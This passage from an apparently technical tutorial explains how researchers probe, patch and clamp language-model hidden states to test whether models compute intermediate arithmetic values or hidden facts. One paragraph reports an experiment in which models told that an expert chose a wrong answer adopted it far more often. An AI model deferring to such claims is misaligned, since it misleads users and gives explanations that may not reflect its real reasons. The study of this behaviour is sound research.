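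Even linear probes can overfit. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan trained theirs on 560 additions, each represented by a hidden state of 2,304 numbers. When a hidden state has more numbers than there are training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, so only its accuracy on problems outside the training set is informative. Regularisation limits overfitting by adding a penalty to the loss, typically λ times the sum of the squared weights. The probe memorises its training data if λ is too small and misses values that the model encodes weakly if λ is too large.

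The linear probe that Li and Subramani use is a ridge regression, which has an exact solution for the weights:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X is a hidden state, each row of Y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and I is the identity matrix. Li and Subramani set λ to 0.01. Researchers who tune λ should use data kept apart from the test set, as they should when choosing a layer. Li and Subramani used 70% of their data for training, 10% for validating such choices and 20% for testing.

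### Reading a curve over layers

If a model computes b, a probe for b should be near chance in the early layers, improve in the middle layers and become accurate before the model's answer is fixed. If b is readable from the start, the probe may be reading it directly from the question. If b becomes readable only after a, the probe may be working backwards from a, since a and k together determine b.

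Yan used this kind of reasoning to study addition in the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 66+75 = ", and the probes used the hidden state at the last token. Yan trained logistic probes on the initial token vectors and on each of the 32 layers, and repeated every experiment five times.

| What the probe predicts | Chance floor | Accuracy over the layers |
|---|---|---|
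| Whether the first number is larger, smaller or equal | 33% | Peaks around layer 10 for two-digit numbers and 14 for four-digit numbers |
| Which of ten neighbouring sums is correct, such as 500 to 509 | 10% | Rises sharply from layer 16 to 19, then stays high |
| Whether a given column produces a carry | 50% | Climbs from layer 14, near its maximum by 19 |
| One digit of a three-digit sum | 10% | Reaches a high plateau after layer 28 |

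Yan also applied the model's own output step to the hidden state at each layer, a technique called the logit lens. On 1,000 three-digit additions, the correct answer first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29.

Yan interprets this sequence as a structured process that resembles computation more than memory or pattern matching. The strongest evidence for this is that sums and carries become readable several layers before the answer does. But the curves for sums and carries level off at about the same depth, so they do not show that the model works out the carries first, as in the school method.

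The gap between the sum and digit probes is also hard to interpret. The numbers from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so a probe that distinguishes them is identifying that digit. It succeeds by layer 19, while the probe for the last digit of any three-digit sum levels off about nine layers later. But the first probe was trained on about 3,200 examples with sums in a narrow range, and the second on about 800 with sums of any size. The second probe may level off later because its task is harder, rather than because the model represents the digit later.

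Yan chose this model partly because it gave the clearest probe results of those tried, although two mathematics-tuned models were more accurate at addition (98% and 97%, against 94%). The stages appear in largely the same order in the other models, but the clearest example may exaggerate how distinct they usually are. A bag of heuristics could also produce these curves, because a linear probe could add up the contributions of many narrow rules just as the model's output step does.

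### What the reading assumes

Probe accuracy can rise from layer to layer even if the model has learned nothing. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the error rate fell from 8% to 2% across layers with random weights. Running the same probes on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of a rise occurs without training.

Another assumption is that the inputs, d1 and d2, are already available when b is still unreadable. In an image classifier, each layer gets all its input from the one before, so the total information about the label cannot increase with depth, although it can become easier to read. At a single token position in a language model, the information can increase, because attention brings it in from earlier positions. At the last token, b may be unreadable in the early layers only because d1 and d2 have not arrived yet.

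Sun and colleagues checked for this by probing for the digits of the two numbers being added. At layer 5, their probes identified each digit with 88–100% accuracy, but the first digit of the sum became readable only much deeper in the network. The arrival of the inputs therefore does not explain the later rise in accuracy on the sum. The result is weaker evidence that the probes did not do the addition themselves, because 560 examples may be too few to teach a probe to add even when it can read the digits.

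A linear probe can do some addition by itself. If the hidden state contains d1 and d2 as two separate numbers, the probe can compute d1 + d2 by giving them equal weight. A probe that always added them, ignoring the sign, would get b right in 45% of the 1,210 problems.

A linear probe could not reach 100% accuracy if the hidden state held the digits and the sign only as separate contributions. For example, changing the second digit from 4 to 5 should move the prediction from 4 to 5 when 0 + 4 becomes 0 + 5, but from 5 to 4 when 9 − 4 becomes 9 − 5. If the contributions were separate, this change would have the same effect on the probe's scores in both cases, so the probe would get at least one of the four answers wrong. Near-perfect accuracy on both signs therefore means that the model has combined at least some of its inputs, though perhaps only the minus sign with the digit after it.

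Even then, as Yan acknowledges, a readable value is not necessarily one that the model uses.

### When the model's answer is wrong

A probe can be trained to predict either the model's answer or the correct answer, which differ when the model makes a mistake. Sun and colleagues trained probes for both. Because Gemma 2 2B got only about 1% of some 320,000 additions wrong, they selected 800 problems with a balance of right and wrong answers.

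In the late layers, the circular, logistic and multilayer probes predicted the true first digit more than 90% of the time, about as accurately as they predicted the digit the model wrote. A probe that only reproduced the model's answer would have matched the true digit in only half of the cases. The hidden states must therefore contain information about the correct digit even when the model writes another one. Sun and colleagues think it more likely that the probes refine partial, noisy information that the model's output step fails to use than that the model holds a clean copy of the correct answer.

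Disagreement between the two probes also predicts an error by the model. Several error detectors, either based on this disagreement or trained directly to detect errors, were over 90% accurate. Without further training, they were about 85% accurate on the intermediate steps of word problems when the model wrote each step as an equation. When the steps were in ordinary prose, the best detector was 72% accurate. Testing on word problems is much stricter than testing on held-out additions in the original format, and the detectors' accuracy suggests that the model represents results in a similar way across these settings.

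However, these probes predict only the first digit of a three-digit sum. A rough estimate of the sum is often enough to get that digit right, so the results are weak evidence of whether the model adds column by column.

### Readings before and during a chain of thought

Kudo and colleagues trained a linear probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable, using 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. They treated a value as available from the first token where a probe on at least one layer exceeded 90% accuracy. Thresholds between 85% and 95% gave similar results.

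Their five task levels vary the number of steps, the order of the equations and whether there is an irrelevant equation. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best accuracies were:

| Level and example | Value | Steps needed | Before the chain | During the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a = 1 + b, b = 2; a = ? | b | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | a | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| 2: a = 2 + 3, b = 1 + a; b = ? | a | 1 | 49.2% | 100% |
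| | b | 2 | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| 3: a = 1 + b, b = 2 + 3; a = ? | b | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | a | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| 4: level 3 with c = 4 + 5 added | b | 1 | 47.7% | 100% |
| | a | 2 | 17.2% | 100% |
| | c | 1 (irrelevant) | 43.7% | 23.7% |
| 5: a = 1 + b, b = 2 + c, c = 1 + 2; a = ? | c | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | b | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | a | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

(For a at level 3, another table in the paper gives 100% during the chain.)

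Until the chain begins, probe accuracy stays below 90% for every value that takes at least one step to compute, and it never reaches 90% for the irrelevant c. At level 3, all nine models follow this pattern, with probe accuracy for b between 29% and 67% before the chain. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute each sub-answer as they write, rather than working out the answer while reading the problem.

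The high probe readings during the chain add little support for this. At level 3, probe accuracy for b crosses the threshold just before Qwen2.5-7B writes the value of b. The hidden state at that point determines the next token, so if the model writes the right digit, a probe can almost certainly read b from that state. Llama3.2-3B illustrates the connection, since it solved 93% of the level 3 problems and the best probe for a also reached 93%.

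Before the chain, the probes for *a* at level 3 have exactly the same best accuracy, 17.8%, on five of the nine models. This is probably the share of test problems with the most common answer, which a probe can match by always predicting that answer. These probes seem to have found nothing about *a*, which supports the claim that the models had not yet worked it out, at least in a linearly readable form.

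The readings of about 50% for b are well above chance, and choosing the best of about 420 position and layer combinations would inflate them by only about three percentage points if the test problems were independent. But they are harder to interpret because they are also close to the 45% that a probe could get by adding the digits and ignoring the sign. Accuracy for each expression would help distinguish digit-adding from a half-finished calculation, since a digit-adding probe would do well on additions and fail on most subtractions.

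Kudo and colleagues suggest that the low readings for c at level 4 may mean the model avoids computing values it doesn't need. Before the chain, though, c is almost as readable as b (43.7% against 47.7%). A large difference appears only during the chain, where the model writes down b but not c.

Qwen2.5-7B also seems to do more of the calculation before answering when the answer format doesn't let it write out the steps. Kudo and colleagues found that when the examples in the prompt showed direct answers, the model still solved 77.8% of the level 3 problems, and pre-answer probe accuracy for b rose to 69.1% at its highest.

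In this format, no value reached the 90% threshold at any position. Kudo and colleagues suggest that a model that cannot solve a problem may have no readable sub-answer either. But a could hardly have reached the threshold, because the model answered more than a fifth of the problems incorrectly. Comparing the readings for b on correctly and incorrectly answered problems would test their suggestion directly.

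## Ruling out other reasons for a successful probe

A probe may predict b accurately even though the model never computes it. The probe may have memorised which expressions go with which values, learned to add, or combined copies of the digits. In studies that draw on several datasets, it may only be recognising which dataset each question came from. Researchers need a different control for each possibility.

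### Control labels and selectivity

To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained a second probe on meaningless labels. The real task was to identify each word's part of speech, one of 45 classes, from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random class and kept it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. A probe can predict such labels only by recognising the word and remembering its class. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

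selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The large neural probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real labels but by 21.6 points on the control labels. The large probe could have memorised much of the task, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparisons between layers can also depend on whether accuracy or selectivity is used, since layer 1 gave slightly higher accuracy but layer 2 gave higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because probes can identify individual words more easily in layer 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey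 of methods for studying models' internals, still presents the same formula.

In the running example, expressions take the place of words. Researchers could assign "2 + 3" a random digit as its control label and use the same label for every problem that contains "2 + 3". With only 110 expressions, even a linear probe could memorise all the control labels if each expression leaves a distinct pattern.

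Random control labels are useful only if the same expressions appear in training and testing. Kudo and colleagues kept their test expressions out of the training set. This split already prevents a probe from memorising the test labels, so a control probe would score at chance. The split cannot detect a probe that has learned to add, and neither can the control labels, because random labels follow no rule that a probe could learn.

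Control labels can also test whether a probe relies on other cues. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will produce a correct direct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The paper scores each probe by the chance that it ranks a successful state above a failed one. All 50 main probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B, so they detected more than position.

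A probe can score high on control labels without being too powerful. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74% on random labels for words, about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although it had been the most selective in a different test. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. If the hidden state clearly identifies a word, even a simple probe can assign that word any label.

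Researchers can also shuffle the labels across individual problems, so that "2 + 3" has the label 5 in one problem and 8 in another. The probe then has nothing consistent to memorise, and its accuracy on test problems should be at chance. Repeating the whole analysis on many shuffled sets, including the choice of layer and position, shows how high the best score gets by luck. An untrained copy of the model is another useful comparison, because its random layers still carry traces of the digits from one position to another.

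### Information already in the question

The value of b follows from the question, so in one sense the information is there before the model does anything. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make this point precise. Let T be the quantity a probe predicts and R the hidden states. The information that R gives about T is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

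Here H(T) is the uncertainty about T, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. For b, H(T) is 3.1 bits. The question removes all of this uncertainty, so it contains 3.1 bits of information about b.

The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, says that processing cannot add information. If S is the question and f is any function, then

I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

A model's hidden states are a function of the question, so they can't contain more information about b than the question does. Pimentel and colleagues add that if every question produces different hidden states, one could in principle recover the question from them, so they contain exactly as much about b as the question does. That would be true of most untrained networks too, so we learn almost nothing about a model from the fact that its hidden states contain b.

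A probe's average loss sets a lower bound on the information:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − average loss

A probe for b with an average loss of 0.57 nats (0.82 bits) would show that the hidden states contain at least 2.3 of the 3.1 bits. A more accurate probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the best probe available, however complex. They think it is a false choice to ask whether the representation encodes a property or the probe has learned the task.

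That advice makes sense for measuring information, but researchers who study mechanisms also need to know what form the information takes. Later layers can use the value of b much more easily if they can read it with a weighted sum than if they have to work it out from scattered traces of the digits. Pimentel and colleagues recognise that a model can make information easier to extract, and they call for a rigorous measure of this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers one. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to describe the probe, so memorising many arbitrary labels takes many bits.

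Pimentel and colleagues also propose comparing the hidden states with a reduced version of them, c(R):

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

In their experiments, c(R) kept the identity of the word and discarded its context. They compared multilingual BERT, a version of Google's 2018 language model, with fixed word vectors in eleven languages, and found that most of what the probes could predict came from the words themselves. For parts of speech, BERT gave more information than the word vectors in only five languages, and the gain was always less than 9% of the total uncertainty. In the other six, the estimated gain was slightly negative, which is impossible in theory and reflects estimation error. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12%.

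For a layer-wise probe, the simplest baseline is layer 0, the initial token vectors. At the token "3" in b = 2 + 3, layer 0 contains the second digit but not the first digit or the sign. The best guess from the second digit alone is right for 21% of the 1,210 problems, against a chance floor of 18%. At the final "?", layer 0 is the same for every problem, so a probe can't beat 18% there. Higher accuracy in later layers shows that information has arrived from other positions, but the model may not have combined that information.

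An input-only baseline is a stricter comparison because its classifier sees the text of the question instead of the hidden states. In an informal experiment from 2026, Qwen2.5-1.5B read about 4,000 simulated login sessions. Three failed attempts locked the account, and logging out reset the count. Each session was in one of six states, such as "two failures" or "locked". The transcripts never stated which one, but a linear probe identified it 88.6% of the time. A classifier that saw only the text reached 76.9%, so much of the probe's accuracy could have come from the presence of particular events.

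In the more informative cases, the same events could lead to different states depending on their order. No method that ignores order could score above 60.4% on these cases. The text classifier got 53% and the probe 80.8%. Because the probe saw only one hidden state at a time, the model itself must have done at least some of the order tracking.

But the probe could not tell two failures from a locked account. On the order-dependent cases in these two states, its accuracy was 50.8%, about chance. Control labels based on the wording of the transcripts also showed that high accuracy in the early layers came partly from memorised templates. The experimenter therefore reported results from layer 18, even though raw accuracy was highest at layer 4.

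### Labels that coincide with datasets

Some researchers probe for the kind of reasoning a model uses rather than for a particular value. This usually requires collecting different kinds of questions, which often differ in other ways too.

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a linear feature that separates reasoning from recall. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the last token over reasoning questions and over memory questions, and took the difference:

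r = mean(reasoning) − mean(memory)

In eight models from four families, this direction mostly separated reasoning questions from memory questions, especially in the middle layers. Adding r to the hidden states for reasoning questions, or subtracting it for memory questions, raised accuracy by 0.8 to 15.5 percentage points in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Hong and colleagues conclude that the direction controls whether a model reasons or recalls.

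One concern is that r captures differences between datasets rather than between reasoning and memory. Two sets of school mathematics problems, one in English and one in several languages, went entirely into the reasoning group. PopQA, a set of factual questions, and the humanities part of a Chinese exam collection went entirely into the memory group. For these four datasets, a classifier could get every label right just by recognising which dataset a question came from.

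Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model*, show how serious this problem can be. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, which they took to represent three modes of reasoning:

- LogiQA 2.0, for deduction (drawing a conclusion that must follow).
- ARC-Challenge, for induction (generalising from examples).
- αNLI, for abduction (choosing the best explanation).

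A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the mode with 100% accuracy. Shuffling the labels 5,000 times never produced a comparable score, which rules out luck but not a confound. A probe trained to identify the dataset necessarily reached 100% too, because the two sets of labels were identical.

Sahoo and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of format. They used regression to predict each hidden state from its dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, then subtracted the prediction. A probe on what remained identified the mode about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They concluded that format explained the entire separation.

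This conclusion goes too far. Every LogiQA question has the label "deduction", so removing what the dataset predicts also removes what the label predicts. After the subtraction, the average hidden state is almost the same in all three groups, so a linear probe can't tell them apart. Regressing out any label would have the same effect. If a model had computed b perfectly and researchers regressed out the value of b, a linear probe for b would also fall to about chance.

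The result therefore shows that this design cannot separate reasoning mode from dataset, but Qwen3-14B may still represent a difference between modes. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may have removed genuine signal, and leave a version that removes only option count and response length to future work. Option count can't fully explain the probe's success, because it remained nearly perfect when they compared only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four options.

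They also offer evidence that does not depend on the regression, but it is weak. When they matched the model's written reasoning to descriptions of the three modes, the match was the intended mode in 42.5% of cases. They describe this as close to chance, but it is nine points above chance over several hundred questions, which is too large a gap to be luck. They then tried to correct wrong answers by pushing the hidden states from one mode towards another. This corrected 40% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for random directions, but the test used at most 15 questions.

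The same objection applies only partly to Hong and colleagues' design, because they also divided a single dataset. GPT-4o rated every question in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure reasoning. Questions rated above 0.5 went into the reasoning group and the rest into the memory group. In Llama3-8B, a question's position along r had a rank correlation of 0.84 with this rating. Differences between datasets can't explain this correlation, since all the questions come from MMLU-Pro.

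Differences in subject matter might still explain the probe's success. Questions that GPT-4o rates as reasoning are probably more often about mathematics or physics and contain more numbers. Hong and colleagues report that reasoning questions from different subjects fall in the same region, which is some evidence against this explanation, but matching questions within each subject on length, numbers and difficulty would be a stronger test.

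A more basic limitation is that the labels describe the questions rather than how the model answered them. Weakening the reasoning direction lowered accuracy less on the original GSM8K problems than on GSM-Symbolic's variants, so Hong and colleagues suspect that models answered some GSM8K problems from memory. To find a feature of recall itself, researchers would need to compare problems that were in the model's training data with similar problems that were not.

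Adding r improved accuracy, which is evidence that the direction affects the model's answers. However, the main results compare the altered models with unaltered ones, so they don't show whether a random direction of the same size would have helped less. One analysis used 184 questions that Llama3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along r conflicted with GPT-4o's rating. Shifting the hidden states raised accuracy on these questions from 0 to 21%. Accuracy could only rise from zero, so any disturbance might have produced part of this gain.

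A task generator avoids the dataset problem because it can give every question the same format while varying b. But a probe for b can still rely on copies of the digits.

### Copied digits that probes miss

Merin tested what a probe can read about a digit that the model only has to copy. The test extended minimal pairs, which are two prompts that differ in a single token, to families of ten prompts. Merin made each family from a word problem by setting the last digit of one number to each value from 0 to 9, so any difference between the hidden states within a family must come from that digit. There were 137 families, based on 77 questions.

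A standard probe is given one prompt at a time and tested on kinds of problem that weren't in its training data. At the last token of the prompt, it identified the digit only 12–27% of the time, where chance is 10%. Merin then subtracted the average hidden state of each family of ten prompts, which removes whatever those prompts have in common, and trained the same kind of probe on the differences. Its accuracy averaged 79–88% in three models and was 92–97% in a fourth, Ouro-1.4B. The digit was therefore present in the hidden state at the last token, although the standard probe usually failed to identify it.

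The digit was hard to read because it changed the hidden state only slightly. In Ouro-1.4B, the variation within a family was about 5–7% of the variation between questions, and the two lay largely along the same directions. More training data helped, but the best standard probe still reached only 52% after 45,000 training questions.

The minimal-pair probe needs all ten versions of a question, so it can show that a digit is present but can't identify it from a single new prompt. Digits are also easier to read when the prompts vary less. With bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", where only the numbers change, a standard probe read both numbers with 96–100% accuracy.

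A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. Merin repeated Kudo and colleagues' task with Qwen2.5-7B and tried to read d1, the first digit in the equation for b, at the last token of the question. He got only 59% accuracy with a standard probe but 100% with minimal pairs. Kudo and colleagues' 90% threshold, applied to the standard probe, would count d1 as absent at that token.

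The login experiment's conclusion that the model did not keep a count of failures calls for similar caution. Two new probes, each trained on half of the data, agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe had got wrong. This low agreement is evidence against the model having kept a clearly readable but wrong count. The model could still have kept a count in a form too faint for either probe to detect.

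### The copy ceiling

In Ouro-1.4B, tests with minimal pairs can detect even an irrelevant colour word at the last token with 99–100% accuracy, so a probe for b may succeed by detecting only traces of d1 and d2.

To measure how accurate a probe can be using only copies of the input digits, Merin trains the same linear probe on a simple code for those digits instead of on hidden states. The code has a separate entry for each possible digit, set to 1 if that digit is present and 0 otherwise. The probe's accuracy on this code is the copy ceiling. Only accuracy above this ceiling on hidden states suggests that the model has combined the digits.

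The ceiling could be 100% if the running example contained only additions, since a linear probe can add two digits by itself. A perfect probe for b would then show only that the model had copied the digits. Merin usually has the probe predict the remainder after dividing the value by 5. Sums then wrap round, so a simple weighted sum no longer works. Using 5 also avoids a problem with last digits. Because d1 + d2 and d1 − d2 are always both odd or both even, a probe that predicted last digits by detecting only this parity would seem to have partly read both values.

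Probe accuracy above the copy ceiling doesn't show that the model has done the right calculation. Merin asked Ouro-1.4B for simple sums and probed the last token before the answer. Accuracy for the sum of the two numbers was 37 percentage points above its copy ceiling. Accuracy for the difference, which the question did not ask for, was 46 points above its ceiling. The model had mixed the numbers in a way that let probes read several combinations of them.

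### The operation swap

If a model has computed b, the readable combination should change with the sign in the question. It should be d1 + d2 for additions and d1 − d2 for subtractions. Merin's operation swap tests this with sets of problems that are identical except for the operation. Let E(sum) and E(difference) measure how strongly the hidden states encode each combination. Then

D+ = E(sum) − E(difference), on addition problems

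D− = E(difference) − E(sum), on subtraction problems

I = (D+ + D−) / 2

A model that always favours differences, regardless of the question, would have a lower D+ and a higher D−. The two effects cancel in I, which therefore measures only how far the encoding follows the operation.

Merin's original version used accuracy above the copy ceiling as E, and it failed a test with a known answer. In that test, Qwen2.5-7B solved problems like the running example in a short format, "b = 5, a = 6", and wrote b correctly 91% of the time. One token before the model writes b, its hidden state must contain b in some form. The model had clearly combined the digits there, with accuracy 25 points above the ceiling. But the value of I was only 0.017, below the minimum of 0.05 that Merin had set.

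At that token, the probe could read the sum and the difference almost perfectly, but it could also read four random functions of d1 and d2 with 99–100% accuracy. The test failed because these accuracies were too close to tell apart. When a hidden state has a distinct pattern for every pair of digits, a linear probe can learn almost any function of the pair. Hewitt and Liang's control labels show that probes can also learn arbitrary labels for words.

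Merin replaced accuracy with a share of variance, E. The calculation removes the part of the hidden states that copies of the digits can explain, then groups the remaining states by the digits' sum or difference. E is the share of the remaining variance that the group averages explain. It can show which combination of the digits shapes the hidden states most, even if a probe can read every combination perfectly.

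Passing the test requires D+ and D− to both be positive, and I to be clearly above zero and at least 0.30 times the average share of the combination the problem needs. Merin set the 0.30 threshold using 420 sets of artificial hidden states that contained copies and random mixtures of the digits but no computed value. The highest ratio among them was 0.19. The revised test then passed two new checks with known answers, with ratios of 0.65 for a in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.48 for b in a Mistral model. It gave no false positives on 420 new artificial sets, but one in a later group of 270.

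On Kudo and colleagues' task, Merin's results were inconclusive. Accuracy for b was 12–38 points above the copy ceiling before the chain of thought, so Qwen2.5-7B had combined the digits in some way while reading. But the states favoured the difference on both addition and subtraction problems, and only a small part of the signal depended on the operation. This pattern doesn't show that b was absent, because it also appeared in the short-format check three tokens before the model wrote b.

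A model can also pass the test without using the value. Small models that Merin trained from scratch passed at positions where the value was readable but nothing later depended on it.

### An unwritten total in Ouro-1.4B

Ouro-1.4B is a looped model, which means it passes its hidden states through the same layers up to four times before producing a token. One hope for such models is that the extra passes let them carry out reasoning steps without writing them down. Merin tested this with word problems such as "Maya has 30 stickers, gets 30 more and uses 13. How many are left?" If the three numbers are x, y and z (a, b and c in the paper), the answer is x + y − z, or 47. The model never writes the intermediate total of 60.

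Merin probed the hidden state just before the last digit of the answer. In two studies, accuracy for x + y was 21 and 22 points above the copy ceiling. All these problems involved addition, so the result could have reflected a general tendency to encode sums. A third study therefore paired problems in which a friend gives Maya stickers with problems in which the friend takes some. Accuracy above the copy ceiling was as follows.

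| Combination | Friend gives stickers | Friend takes stickers |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | 21 points | 8 points |
| x − y | 8 points | 27 points |

The combination the problem needs is the more readable one. The accuracy-based value of I was 0.157, only slightly above the 0.14 that random mixing reached in artificial data. The revised test gave stronger support, with a ratio of 0.63, above the required 0.30. The tens digit of the answer could also have revealed the operation, because it depends on whether the last digits carry or borrow. After Merin removed this influence, the ratio was 0.57, above the threshold of 0.25 recalculated for this design.

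The signal was small, however. On problems that required addition, x + y accounted for 0.6% of the remaining variation and x − y for 0.4%. On problems that required subtraction, the figures were 0.1% and 0.8%.

A probe for x + y could also succeed even if the model never computes that total as an intermediate step. The answer is x + y − z, so adding z back to it gives x + y. In the sticker problem, 47 + 13 is 60. No probe for x + y can therefore distinguish a hidden state that contains this total from one that combines the answer with a copy of z.

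Probing earlier in the problem could help, because the model can't subtract z before reading it. The revised test was inconclusive at the end of the sentence that gives y. Merin estimates that it would probably have detected a signal for x + y as strong as the later one. A weaker signal is still possible, but there is no positive evidence that Ouro-1.4B forms x + y as it reads. Testing whether the model uses the later signal at all requires clamping and patching.

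## Testing whether the model uses the value

Ouro-1.4B's hidden states contain a signal for the unwritten total x + y, but the model may produce its answer without using it. Later layers use only certain directions in a hidden state, and later tokens use only some of the earlier positions. A probe detects the value even if it lies in a direction or at a token that nothing later depends on, or if it appears only after the answer is determined.

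To test whether a model uses a value, researchers change the value and see whether the output changes. In an early version of this test, *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's hidden states and measured how much its word predictions worsened. The properties that probes read best were not necessarily the ones the predictions depended on. In arithmetic, replacing a value is more informative than removing it, because if the model uses the value, each replacement should lead to a particular new answer. Removal can lower accuracy just by damaging the hidden state.

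### Patching one run with another

Patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with one from another run. For example, the two runs could use the problems "a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 1", with the answer 6, and "a = 2 + b, b = 3 + 2", with the answer 7.

1. Run the second problem and save its hidden state at a chosen token and layer.
2. Run the first problem up to the same point.
3. Put the saved hidden state in place of the original one and let the model finish.
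4. Record whether the answer has changed from 6 to 7, and repeat this for many pairs of problems.

If the answer usually becomes 7, the hidden state contains information that helps determine the answer. If the answer stays at 6, the model may not use that position, or it may have a second copy of the same information elsewhere. Patching several positions at once helps rule out a second copy.

Patching the whole hidden state can't show which information in it the model used. The state at the last digit of the second problem contains the digit 2 whether or not the model has already added it to 3, so the patched model could compute b = 5 from that digit later.

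### Restricting the patch to one value

A clamp is a patch that replaces only the directions that encode the candidate value. To find the directions for b, Merin groups many problems by the value of b and averages the hidden states in each group, after subtracting whatever the problems in a family have in common. The differences between ten such averages span at most nine dimensions. Let U be a matrix whose columns are perpendicular vectors of length one that span these dimensions, and let h and h′ be the hidden states of the two problems. The clamp changes h to

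h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)

Multiplying by UUᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies in b's directions. For example, if the first number in h encoded b and the other numbers encoded everything else, the clamp would replace the first number and leave the others unchanged.

In practice, b's directions overlap with those of the copied digits, so clamping b also replaces part of the copies. Merin therefore first removes the copied digits' directions from U. This protects the copies from the clamp, but it may also remove most of b.

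### Positive and negative controls

The usual positive control replaces the whole state. If that leaves the answer unchanged, a clamp at the same point was unlikely to have an effect. The usual negative control replaces a random set of directions of the same size. Merin counts a value as used if the clamp produces the predicted answer in at least 10 percentage points more pairs than the random control does, and the confidence interval for the difference is above zero. It counts the value as unused if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points, and as unclear otherwise.

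The clamp also has to work in cases where the answer is known. Clamping b one token before Qwen2.5-7B wrote it in a short chain of thought changed the digit the model wrote in 61% of pairs. Clamping b at the token where it was written changed a, four tokens later, in 81% of pairs. Merin points out that these successes were almost guaranteed, since b was the next token in the first case and the current token in the second.

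A harder test used small transformers trained from scratch on a task that required a value they never wrote down and used eight tokens later. The clamp detected the value's use in all five models, with gains of 60 to 98 points. But when Merin also removed the directions of both input numbers, only 26–44% of the value's directions remained, and the clamp detected its use in just three models. In a fourth model, the rule classed the value as unused, although clamping without the removal changed the answer in 97% of pairs. A negative result therefore means little unless the clamp has succeeded elsewhere with a similar share of the value's directions left.

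Random directions are also an easy negative control to beat. In Qwen2.5-7B, whose hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, nine random directions contain on average 0.25% of the squared difference between two hidden states, so replacing them hardly changes anything. Directions fitted to data tend to lie where hidden states vary most, even if the labels are meaningless.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) told models answering multiple-choice questions that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models then had to explain their choice, and the experiment tested whether they used the expert's claim internally when producing the explanation.

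In all three repetitions on one model, a direction fitted to the claim had a larger effect on the explanation than a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction Eftekharizadeh fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of that effect, so most of it didn't depend on which answer the expert had named. Eftekharizadeh recommends reporting only the excess over such a control, and treating a failed test as "not established" rather than as proof that the model doesn't use the variable.

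This objection is weaker against Merin's large effects, because Merin counts a change only if the model gives the specific answer the replacement predicts. General disturbance would be unlikely to produce that answer in most pairs, though it could more easily explain an effect of a few percentage points.

### An unwritten country

Merin's clearest example of a model using a value comes from two-hop recall, in which the model must combine two facts. The prompt was "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", and Qwen2.5-7B had to continue with the capital without naming the country. The test used 1,038 cities in 25 countries, and the model answered correctly for every city. Replacing Lyon's hidden state with Osaka's, for example, should change the answer from Paris to Tokyo.

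A pilot experiment replaced the whole state after different layers. The first two columns of percentages show how often the answer became the other country's capital.

| Layer | Patch at the city's last token | Patch at the prompt's last token | Country readable at the prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82–84% | 0–5% | 81% |
| 12 | 82–84% | 0–5% | 92–100% |
| 16 | 72% | 0–5% | 92–100% |
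| 20 | 58% | 0–5% | 92–100% |
| 24 | 0% | 100% | 92–100% |

From layer 12 on, a simple classifier could nearly always identify the country at the last token, but replacing that token's entire activation had almost no effect until after layer 20. The model seems to have taken the information it used from the city's token, somewhere between layers 16 and 24. Probing only the last token would therefore have found the country at a place where the model was not using it.

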